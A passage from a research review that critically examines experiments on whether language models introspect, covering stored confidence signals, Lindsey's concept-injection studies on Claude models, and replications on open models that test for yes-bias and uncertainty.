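The order of the text matters because a token can draw only on what comes before it. If the model works out its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, the newline should contain no confidence signal that affects the rating. If it judges the answer immediately and stores the result, changing the activations at the newline should change the rating.

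The results favoured storage. Adding a high-confidence direction at the newline raised the rating and adding a low-confidence direction reduced it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages. The model could then no longer judge the answer, and its confidence rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the newline in a single layer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

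They also swapped newline activations between questions. Putting an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the newline activation evidently represents a level of confidence and not just the content of an answer.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the prompt and counted how often the first token of the rating changed:

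| Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, as in the control |
| All later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline can still read that token | 20% |
| All later tokens to every answer token | 70% |
| The same, but the newline can still read the answer | 40% |

Direct access to the answer is hardly necessary at the final colon, which is strong evidence that the model does not judge the answer from scratch at that point. But when only the newline had direct access to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so other tokens must normally carry some of the information. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no effect on the rating, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

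### A judgement of the answer or a memory of giving it

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically, before the prompt asks for it. This result is partly an effect of the design. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, which could lead it to evaluate the answer. The model also reads the answer in the prompt instead of producing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading and producing an answer lead to identical activations, but this holds only if all the preceding text is also identical. When the model rated the same answers in the run that produced them and again in a later run, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63.

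The ratings may therefore be judgements of the answer, like P(True), rather than records of how sure the model was when it chose that answer. Inserting answers written by another model could distinguish the two. If the newline signal predicted ratings equally well for those answers, it would be a judgement of answers in general.

Two results suggest that the rating draws on more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the newline activations explained a further 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the rating.

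Kumaran and colleagues say this supports a "second-order" account. In neuroscience, the term means that confidence draws on signals partly separate from those behind the decision. Singh and colleagues use it more strictly, for a representation of another representation. A judgement of how well an answer fits a question represents a relation between two pieces of text and need not represent any state of the model. The additional information also did not make stated confidence more accurate than the answer's average token probability, which had a slightly higher AUROC.

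Kim looked for a signal that appears before the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy of the probabilities for the first answer token averaged 0.46 on trivia questions the model got right and 2.17 on those it got wrong, and it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.804. Kim also measured how much the final token's activation varied across its coordinates. In Qwen and one other model, this variation differed most between right and wrong answers at 61% to 69% of the model's depth, but it predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.633. The location is uncertain, since the largest difference was at 93% in another analysis of Qwen.

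As a causal test, Kim used pairs of questions, such as the capital of Burkina Faso and the capital of France, and gradually replaced the first question's activation with the second's. Average entropy fell from 0.254 to 0.163, but it fell in only 65% of the 20 pairs, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.165$). In a separate comparison, inserting the activation from a known question raised entropy from 1.60 to 3.06. Even a reliable fall would be hard to interpret, because the inserted activation may already contain the answer "Paris". Kim did not measure stated confidence, so the study cannot connect this early signal to a model's reports.

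Having the finished answer seems to improve calibration. Kale (2026) found in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* that confidence stated after answering was consistently better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand.

### Confidence and accuracy as separate signals

A stored signal that controls the rating could still be a poor measure of correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signals for correctness and stated confidence in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained one probe to predict the share of right answers. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

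Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5-7B their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The angle alone cannot establish this, because two probes at right angles can still always agree. This would happen if each probe read a different coordinate of the activation vector and the two coordinates always rose and fell together. Finding the directions by subtracting average activations instead gave a cosine of up to 0.26 in the same model, so the two signals may overlap somewhat.

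When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, this second measure dropped to −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute the drop to reasoning that interferes with confidence. But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction seems a more likely cause.

To test whether the confidence direction affects the stated number, they used 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted activations that led to ratings below 25% from those that led to ratings above 75%. They averaged the differences into a vector $v$ and added it during the rating with strength $\alpha$:

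$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The table gives the results on mathematics problems, with confidence in per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points:

| Model | Confidence at $\alpha = -0.75$ | No steering | $\alpha = 0.75$ | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

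For the last column, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and a program chose the steering strength that would make the model state roughly that number. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The activations therefore contain useful information about accuracy, but the probe and the program did the monitoring rather than the model. The steering vector may also just make the model more likely to state high numbers, since it came from prompts that encouraged the model to do so.

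Miao and Ungar call poor calibration a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but does not use it in its reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests a similar hypothesis, that later training makes the model use an existing but weak self-evaluation in its confidence reports.

Kumaran proposes that stated confidence measures something else, namely how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In his experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he calculated

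$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive value means confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across four models and two sets of questions, the median was 0.13 for ratings in words, 0.20 for numerical ratings and 0.018 for answer probabilities. In Gemma models, the activations after the answer predicted the later choice before the model saw the instructions for it. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

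This pattern doesn't prove that the ratings reflect commitment instead of correctness. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and also stand by it. The two judgements then agree with each other better than with the truth, even though both are attempts to judge correctness. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of each rating that answer probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the later choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. However, a mistake that affected both judgements without affecting the answer probabilities would produce the same result.

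Experiments on Gemma 3 27B, supported by results from two other open models, indicate that stated confidence draws on a signal the model has already computed by the time it reaches the request for a rating. In that sense, the rating reflects an internal state. But the model derives this state from the text of the question and answer, and the experiments give no sign that the state records how the model arrived at the answer. The rating is therefore best understood as the model's early judgement of the text, stored and reported later.

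## Concept injection: the original experiments on Claude models

In a concept-injection experiment, researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations, ask the model whether it notices anything, and compare the reply with what they added. They know the internal state in advance, whereas to check a model's stated confidence they would first have to find out what its internal state is. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so someone who sees only the prompt can only guess whether there was one.

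Lindsey ran such experiments on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic first published the results in October 2025. The experiments used activation steering, which was already a familiar technique. In 2024 Anthropic had used it to inject representations of the Golden Gate Bridge into a version of Claude, which then talked about the bridge incessantly. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of Lindsey's study for general readers, notes that this version seemed unaware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. Lindsey wanted to know whether a model could report an injection before its own text revealed it.

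### Making and adding the vector

To obtain a vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "glaciers", and subtracted their average. For a word $w$ and the baseline words $b$, at a given layer,

$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h_b.$$

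The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a user has asked to hear about something, and leaves mostly what is specific to dust. During the test, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_w$$

The experiments tested strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a strength of 1, the injection adds the full difference between a prompt about dust and an average prompt. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, so the most successful injections were stronger than the signal an actual request about dust produces at that point. The vector also comes from just before the model starts talking about dust, so it may encode a tendency to talk about dust as well as the concept itself.

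In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break before this question and continues until the end of the reply, so the model doesn't have to remember a past event.

For the main experiment, Lindsey used 50 words chosen at random, including "trumpets", "sadness", "algorithms" and "bread". He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, at a temperature of 1.

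### What counted as a success

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A successful reply had to meet four conditions:

- It answers yes, meaning that the model reports noticing an injected thought.
- It names the right concept or a closely related one.
- It reports the thought before, or together with, the first mention of the concept.
- It is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

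The condition about order enforces Lindsey's internality criterion, which excludes reports that a model could have inferred from its own text.

The grader's instructions were strict in some respects. For example, they ruled out "Yes, I detect a dust" because it suggests that the model has perceived a physical object. But they accepted "I find myself being drawn to the idea of dust", which doesn't mention an injection. An urge to talk about dust could produce that sentence, as in Lindsey's thought experiment about the word "love", so a stricter count would leave such replies out.

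### How often the models succeeded

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models, the versions that Anthropic offers to users, reported an injection on any of 100 control trials.

The 20% success rate is imprecise, because ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Lindsey also chose the layer and strength after seeing which worked best, which tends to inflate the figure. Luck is still unlikely to explain the result. If injections made no difference, the chance that ten positive replies would all fall among the 50 injection trials, and none among the 100 controls, would be about 1 in 100,000. The replies also had to name the right concept, which makes luck even less likely.

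For Opus 4.1, success peaked at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought, or mention it before reporting one. A late injection leaves the model few layers to process the concept before saying it, which would explain this pattern. Lindsey took each vector from the same layer where he injected it, so the peak could mean that this layer yields the best concept vectors, that the model responds best to changes there, or both.

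Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but it had some success in all the other categories (concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people). Lindsey used the same strength for every concept. Since the strength multiplies the vector, injecting a concept with a longer vector changes the model's activations more, and this could partly explain the advantage of abstract nouns.

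Among the other models, success did not depend strongly on general capability, but post-training made a large difference. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share a base model with the public ones but were post-trained to minimise refusals. Some of them often reported injections on control trials. When the helpful-only version of Opus 4 did so, it named "apple" and "elephant" most often. But the helpful-only versions of Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 identified injected concepts significantly more often than they gave false positives. Lindsey suggests that some of the older public models do worse because they are reluctant to take part in such exercises.

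Base models had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false positives from correct identifications. He concludes that post-training is key to bringing out the ability. Base models may still have the internal signal that the assistants use, but answer "yes" whatever their activations contain, because "yes" is a plausible continuation of a dialogue in which a researcher injects thoughts into a machine.

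### Successful and failed replies

When Lindsey injected "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the reply began "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and described a sudden awareness of constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper. The experimenter can confirm the injection and its subject, but not the rest of the description, including the claim that the thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented. Some successful replies were more tentative. After an injection of "secrecy", the model reported a possible thought about concealment but added that it might just be reflecting on the nature of the task.

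Most trials failed, in several different ways:

| Failure | Injected concept | Part of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model denies an injection, but the concept affects its words | Ocean | "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" |
| The model reports the injection only after mentioning the concept | Amphitheaters | "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters" |
| It describes the concept as something it perceives | Dust | "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" |
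| It loses track of what it is | Vegetables | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" |
| It doesn't address the question | Poetry | "I find poetry as a living breath" |

The last three failures occurred at high strengths, where the concept took over the reply. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text. At low strengths, the model usually reported that it detected nothing. Anthropic describes a "sweet spot" between the two. But strength does not explain every failure, because the model failed to report some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others.

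The reply about the ocean shows that an injected concept can affect a model's wording without affecting its answer to the question. Lindsey allows that in such cases the model may have detected the injection but not reported it for some other reason, such as a tendency to refuse.

### Simpler explanations

A yes-bias could look like detection, and an urge to talk about the concept could look like identification. The urge certainly exists, since activation steering generally makes models talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore regards the "yes" as the part that needs explaining, and most of his further tests concern it. The results for Opus 4.1 were:

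| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vector, original prompt | about 20% detected and named |
| No injection, original prompt | 0 of 100 reported an injection |
| Concept vector, 20 unrelated questions | no increase in "yes" answers |
| Prompt that also invites the model to discuss a concept of its choice | 18% of 50 trials |
| Random vector at a much greater length | 9 of 100 reported an injection |
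| Concept vector, no explanation of the set-up | 2 of 50 suggested introspection |

To check whether injection made the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

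This rules out a large, general yes-bias, but a moderate one could have escaped notice. If the model reported an injected thought 1% of the time without an injection, 100 control trials would produce no false positives more than a third of the time. An injection that multiplied the odds of "yes" by 25 would raise that 1% to about 20%. But if the model had a 0.001% chance of answering yes to the question about breathing underwater, the same injection would raise it only to 0.025%. A fairer control would use questions with about the same baseline chance of a "yes" as the question about injected thoughts.

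In another prompt, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that he might inject a thought. The model answered yes on 42% of the 50 trials with an injection and on 20% of trials without one. The yes answers could be correct reports that something was unusual, or they could reflect a bias towards yes on a question to which the model has no firm answer. Only two of the replies in the 50 injection trials suggested introspective awareness. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". The explanation in the original prompt therefore matters a great deal, either because it helps the model use a signal it has or because it makes a "yes" more likely in general.

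Lindsey also asked the models "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?". Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. He considers these results less impressive because a tendency to mention the concept is enough to produce them.

Such an urge might even explain the "yes" in the main experiment. A model can settle on a word before writing it, so a model inclined to talk about dust might claim to detect an injected thought because this lets it mention dust. The reply would still meet the condition about order, since the claim comes before the word. Lindsey tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could answer no and still talk about dust. The success rate was 18%, close to the original 20%, which counts against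 this explanation. But 50 trials could easily miss a moderate drop, and answering yes was still one way to bring up the concept.

The tests with random vectors show that the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the main result. A random vector had no effect until it was as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection on only nine of 100 trials.

The direction of the vector matters, but it need not represent a recognisable concept. Lindsey also tried subtracting concept vectors. At strength 4, this made the model report injections about as often as adding them did, but the words it named, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. The model may still have detected a change, in which case detecting an injection and identifying the concept are at least partly separate abilities.

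The controls make a general bias towards "yes" and a simple response to the injection's size unlikely, but they don't rule out a bias limited to questions the model could easily answer either way. Nor do they show how the model arrives at "yes". Lindsey suggests that the model may detect that its activations don't fit the context, perhaps through a narrow mechanism that developed for some other purpose. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that he did not investigate the mechanism, which was left to later circuit studies.

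The study has other limits, most of which Lindsey acknowledges. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment. The concept vectors may also represent more than the intended word. The Claude models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one does better than another. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that the results also come from proprietary models and sampled replies. The study therefore did not establish whether open models behave the same way, or whether the probabilities behind the replies would show signs of detection too weak to appear in the replies themselves.

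### A later injection test on Claude

Lindsey had finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer injection test on Claude that uses a different kind of vector. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes several of its examples from Sonnet 4.5 and explains how the researchers found these vectors. For each word in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance that the model produces the word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a direction that generally makes the model more likely to say the word.

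The researchers told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its mind and asked what, if anything, it noticed. While Claude was reading the question, they injected the direction for "lightning". Claude reported that the thought was about lightning. Anthropic states that the same result held for many other concepts.

This is weaker evidence of detection than the 2025 experiment provides. The summary gives neither a success rate nor a false-positive rate. The researchers also selected the direction because it disposes the model to say "lightning", so we should expect the model to say "lightning" when asked to name a thought.

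Another test from the same study gives clearer evidence that Claude's reports depend on its internal state. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the strongest of these directions in its activations was the one for "soccer". They replaced it with an equally strong one for "rugby", and Claude named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. The report meets Lindsey's grounding criterion because it changed when the researchers changed the state. However, Claude could give this report without representing that it is thinking about a sport, since the activation for "rugby" could lead directly to the word.

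### Thinking about a word on request

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations deliberately. He asked a model to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". At each token he measured how closely the activations aligned with that word's concept vector. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but even in the second case most of them represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Promising a reward or threatening punishment for thinking about the word worked much like telling the model to think or not to think about it. In Opus 4.1 the signal faded by the final layer, so the model could hold the concept in its activations without affecting the text. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspective awareness. Attention heads could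 copy the word from the instruction to later tokens, and copy it more strongly when the prompt marks it as important.

Anthropic later found possible evidence of monitoring in the same kind of task. When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept and it appeared in Claude's activations anyway, the directions for "damn" and "failure" often became active too. Anthropic describes this as if Claude were recognising its own lapse. But these directions show what a model is disposed to say, and text about someone failing to suppress a thought might well continue with "damn". Researchers could test whether Claude is monitoring the concept by suppressing or strengthening it directly, keeping the instruction the same, and checking whether activity in the "damn" direction changes with it.

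In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, applied Lindsey's copying task to 25 open models with between 4 and 744 billion parameters. They measured how far the activations at each token extended in the concept's direction, averaged this over the sentence to get a value $p$, and compared trials with and without the instruction to think about the concept:

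$$d' = \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{think}} - \bar{p}_{\text{none}}}{\text{SD}(p_{\text{none}})}$$

At the best layer, this was 13.96 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.38 for Google's newer Gemma 4 31B. Nearly all the models could also adjust the strength of the concept when asked to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. They were less precise about timing, and none could confine the concept to a particular layer. When told not to think about the concept, most reduced it to about the same level as when they were given no instruction.

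Kowalski and colleagues combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest. Newer models in a family often scored lower than older ones, perhaps because their control takes forms that a single concept direction misses. The scores are mainly useful for ranking these 25 models, since the scale depends partly on the best results in the sample.

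In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 in the base model. Post-training raised it only slightly, to 0.40 and 0.42. Claude's base models, by contrast, had no net success at reporting injections. The two studies used different models, but their results support Lindsey's view that controlling an internal state and reporting on one rely on different mechanisms.

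## Repeat experiments on open models: noticing a change and naming it

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other researchers have repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the right concept. The other researchers score these separately and find that models detect an injection much more often than they identify the concept. The detection rate needs more checking, because a bias towards answering "yes" could inflate it.

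### A repeat with 821 concepts

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who had worked with Song on the stricter definition of introspection, published a large repeat in March 2026 and have since revised it. They used Lindsey's prompt with his 50 words and 771 other common nouns, such as "airport" and "vodka". They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and had Claude 3 Haiku grade the replies. The highest rates were:

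| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Names the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates include only coherent replies, whereas Lindsey counted an incoherent reply as a failure. Suppose an injection makes 60 of 100 replies incoherent, and 12 of the other 40 report an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald would record a detection rate of 30%, but Lindsey's method would give at most 12%. The difference matters most for strong injections at late layers, which made many of Llama's replies incoherent.

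The naming rates also reflect lenient grading, since Haiku was instructed to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "cold" for "snow". There were few control trials, so the false-positive rates are uncertain. No false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 10%, and none in 50 with about 6%. Even those rates would be far below the models' best detection rates.

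The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a smaller attempt on the same Llama model. None of its 400 injection trials met all of Lindsey's conditions, and none of its 80 control trials produced a false positive. After weak injections, the model wrote coherently but did not mention the concept. After strong ones, it filled its replies with words such as "caps" and "beautiful". For the concept "all caps", this shift happened at a strength of about 11. Lederman and Mahowald also saw Llama's coherence collapse at strength 11, and they took their main results from strengths 7 to 10. If the two scales match, only one of the five strengths in the post's main run fell within that range, though a finer search around the shift also found no successful trials.

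The post reports tests of only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model. If success depends on the concept, both could easily be concepts the model never names, so the failure is compatible with a naming rate of 12.9% across 821 concepts. Its author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training. Lederman and Mahowald's results are evidence against this, at least for detection.

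### Noticing without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Part of their evidence is that both models' most common wrong guess at the concept was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

The choice of "apple" may come from a habit unrelated to the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to "Name a word" without injecting anything, it gave "apple" a probability of 96.9%. This probability depends heavily on the exact wording, and fell below 0.01% when the prompt was "What word are you thinking of?" The habit explains Llama's guesses less well, because Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, who gave a plausible answer when they did not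 know the real one.

The second experiment replaced the model's earlier reply in the prompt, "Ok.", with the concept itself, for instance "Blood.", and then asked about an injected thought. This improved naming more than detection. If the model detected injections by recognising their content, a reminder of that content should help it detect them too. But the model could also have copied the word from the conversation, which would improve naming without showing anything about how detection works.

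In the third experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer. Detection stayed at about the same level, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at later layers. This suggests that a vector injected at a late layer helps with naming mainly by pushing the model towards the word while it writes. At layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. The experiment separates detection from naming most clearly at late layers, where the model rarely detected injections anyway. At layer 80, for example, the detection rate was 3.6% when the injection stopped early and 2.4% when it continued.

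The fourth experiment measured how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Qwen had usually said whether it detected an injection well before naming the concept, often with its first token. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model falls back on a default guess unless the injection is strong enough to push it towards the right word. A correct name that comes after 40 words may also fail to meet Lindsey's internality criterion, because those words may already contain clues to the concept.

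The early "yes" and the repeated "apple" are good evidence that Qwen can report an injection without knowing its content. It is less clear whether the correct names show any self-monitoring, because an injected vector tends to make a model say the word anyway. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) controls for this by using a prompt to measure how often steering alone makes a model produce the concept. The study tested six models that process both images and text. Among those that followed the steering-only prompt, only Google's Gemma 3 27B passed this control, naming the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under the steering-only prompt. Random vectors of the same relative strength never led to correct names. Where the other models often detected injections, they did not reliably name the concepts.

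### When an injection makes a model say yes

To check for a general bias towards answering yes, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's control with 20 unrelated questions. They used the ten concepts each model had detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths, which gave 15,000 trials per model. They then tried stranger questions in the format of the original experiment. For instance, they told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them.

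| Question to Qwen3-235B | Share of "yes" with an injection | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 30–60% | The more successful settings |
| Do you have hands you can feel? | 29% | One good setting |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% | One good setting |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | 22.7% | Average of all 75 |
| Do you get tired? | 1.5% | Average of all 75 |
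| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | 0.4% | Average of all 75 |

With an injection, Qwen said yes less than 3% of the time to every unrelated question it had answered correctly without one, except the question about fruit, which may be connected with its preference for "apple". Llama's only exception was the question of whether snakes have eyelids, to which it said yes 11.2% of the time. Detection in both large models therefore passes Lindsey's control. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports a similar result for vision-language models, where injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions.

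The questions about hands and the cow are a harder test. Without an injection, Qwen always rejected the claim about the cow, so the 16.3% comes from combining an injection with this kind of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the higher rate for the question about injected thoughts is consistent with some genuine access to internal states. But that question is also more plausible, because researchers can inject thoughts into a language model but cannot give it hands. A model might therefore accept the claim about injected thoughts more readily.

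They also injected concepts into the model while it read a transcript of a researcher asking another AI model about injected thoughts. At many layers, the model said that the other one had received an injection about as often as it had said so about itself, though the transcript contained no evidence for this. Injections may bias the model towards saying yes in this format, or the model may notice something unusual but attribute it to whichever model the question is about.

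In the first version of their study, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen reported injections at early layers more often in itself than in another model, and they took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. But when they put the question about Qwen itself into a transcript as long as the one about the other model, its detection rate fell to about the same level as for that model, which suggests that prompt length had caused much of the gap. A short prompt about another model, called "Chat", produced many more positive answers, though often still significantly fewer than the original question about Qwen itself. Qwen3-235B therefore still shows some difference between self and other, but the difference depends so much on the wording that Lederman and Mahowald are no longer confident in their earlier conclusion.

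Detection looks much weaker in small models. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, matched Lindsey's 20% success rate with Llama 3.1 8B at the best setting. The revised version of their study lists ten concepts, and if the first version used the same ones, the 20% represents two replies. When they asked the model to choose between "I have injected a thought" about a named word and "I have not", its best accuracy was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. It also did little better than chance at picking the injected concept from a list.

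A later study by the same team shows where the model's "yes" comes from. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" before the model answered, and calculated how much an injection changed it:

$$\Delta = [\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}]_{\text{injected}} - [\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}]_{\text{baseline}}$$

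The experiment measured how far injecting a concept shifted Llama 3.1 8B towards answering "yes", both to a question about an injected thought and to factual questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were nearly equal in size, with an average difference of −0.006. The injection therefore made the model more inclined to say yes to any question, and the results showed no sign that the model had detected it.

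Hahami and colleagues limit this conclusion to small models, since Lindsey found no increase in Claude's positive answers to unrelated questions. The conclusion may also apply only to fairly weak injections, because the strengths ranged from 1 to 5, whereas the setting that had matched Lindsey's success rate used a strength of 9.

### Whether injection only makes the model unsure

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* offers another explanation for the positive answers, based on tests of 14 open models from five families. Its author proposes that an injection disrupts the model's processing and shrinks the gap between its scores for yes and no. A firm "no" then becomes an unsure one, and the model sometimes says "yes". If $g$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and these are the only possible answers, then

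$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

Take an imaginary model in which an injection shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size:

| Question | $g$ before | $P(\text{yes})$ before | $g$ after | $P(\text{yes})$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 27% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | 0.0006% | −2.4 | 8% |

Although the model has detected nothing, it says yes more often to the question about an injected thought because it was already less sure of its "no" on that question. This could also explain why Qwen accepted the claim about injected thoughts more often than the claim about the cow.

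The post compares how far injections shifted models' answers towards "yes" on the question about an injected thought and on the factual questions. The average difference across the 14 models was 0.013, not significantly different from zero, but individual models varied widely. Qwen 1.7B's answer to the question about an injected thought shifted by 4.14 more than its answers to the factual questions, while Qwen 32B's shifted by 2.83 less.

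An average difference near zero is weaker evidence against detection than it seems. In the imaginary model, which detects nothing, $g$ rises by 4 on the question about an injected thought and by 9.6 on the factual question, a difference of −5.6. A model with some ability to detect injections could therefore have a difference of zero, unless it was equally sure of its answers to both kinds of question at the start.

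The post's author also used questions whose correct answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", to separate uncertainty from a yes-bias. A yes-bias should push the model further towards "yes", but growing uncertainty should move it towards "no". The factual questions moved towards "no" in Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B, but towards "yes" in Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B. When the author plotted the questions by their original gap between "yes" and "no", large gaps in either direction generally shrank.

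Lederman and Mahowald's control contains similar evidence. Without an injection, Qwen3-235B wrongly answered yes to two of the 20 questions. With injections, it said yes to those two only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, which fits growing uncertainty better than a yes-bias. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so the model may have been unsure of those two answers from the start. The uncertainty explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. Its answers to all the questions shifted by the same amount, which looks more like a constant push towards "yes", unless the model was about equally sure of each answer.

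Shrinking the gap can raise the share of "yes" answers to 50% but no higher, because it never reverses the model's preference. Qwen's best detection rate, 53.9%, is just above that limit. Since this is the highest rate across many settings and counts only coherent answers, the small excess does not rule out the explanation.

Another of the post's tests injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model whether it had detected a thought about a different one, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models said yes significantly more often when the question named the injected concept. The post treats this as evidence that the models do not represent their own state. But a model that detects a disturbance without identifying its content would give the same result, so the test can't distinguish the uncertainty explanation from Lederman and Mahowald's account.

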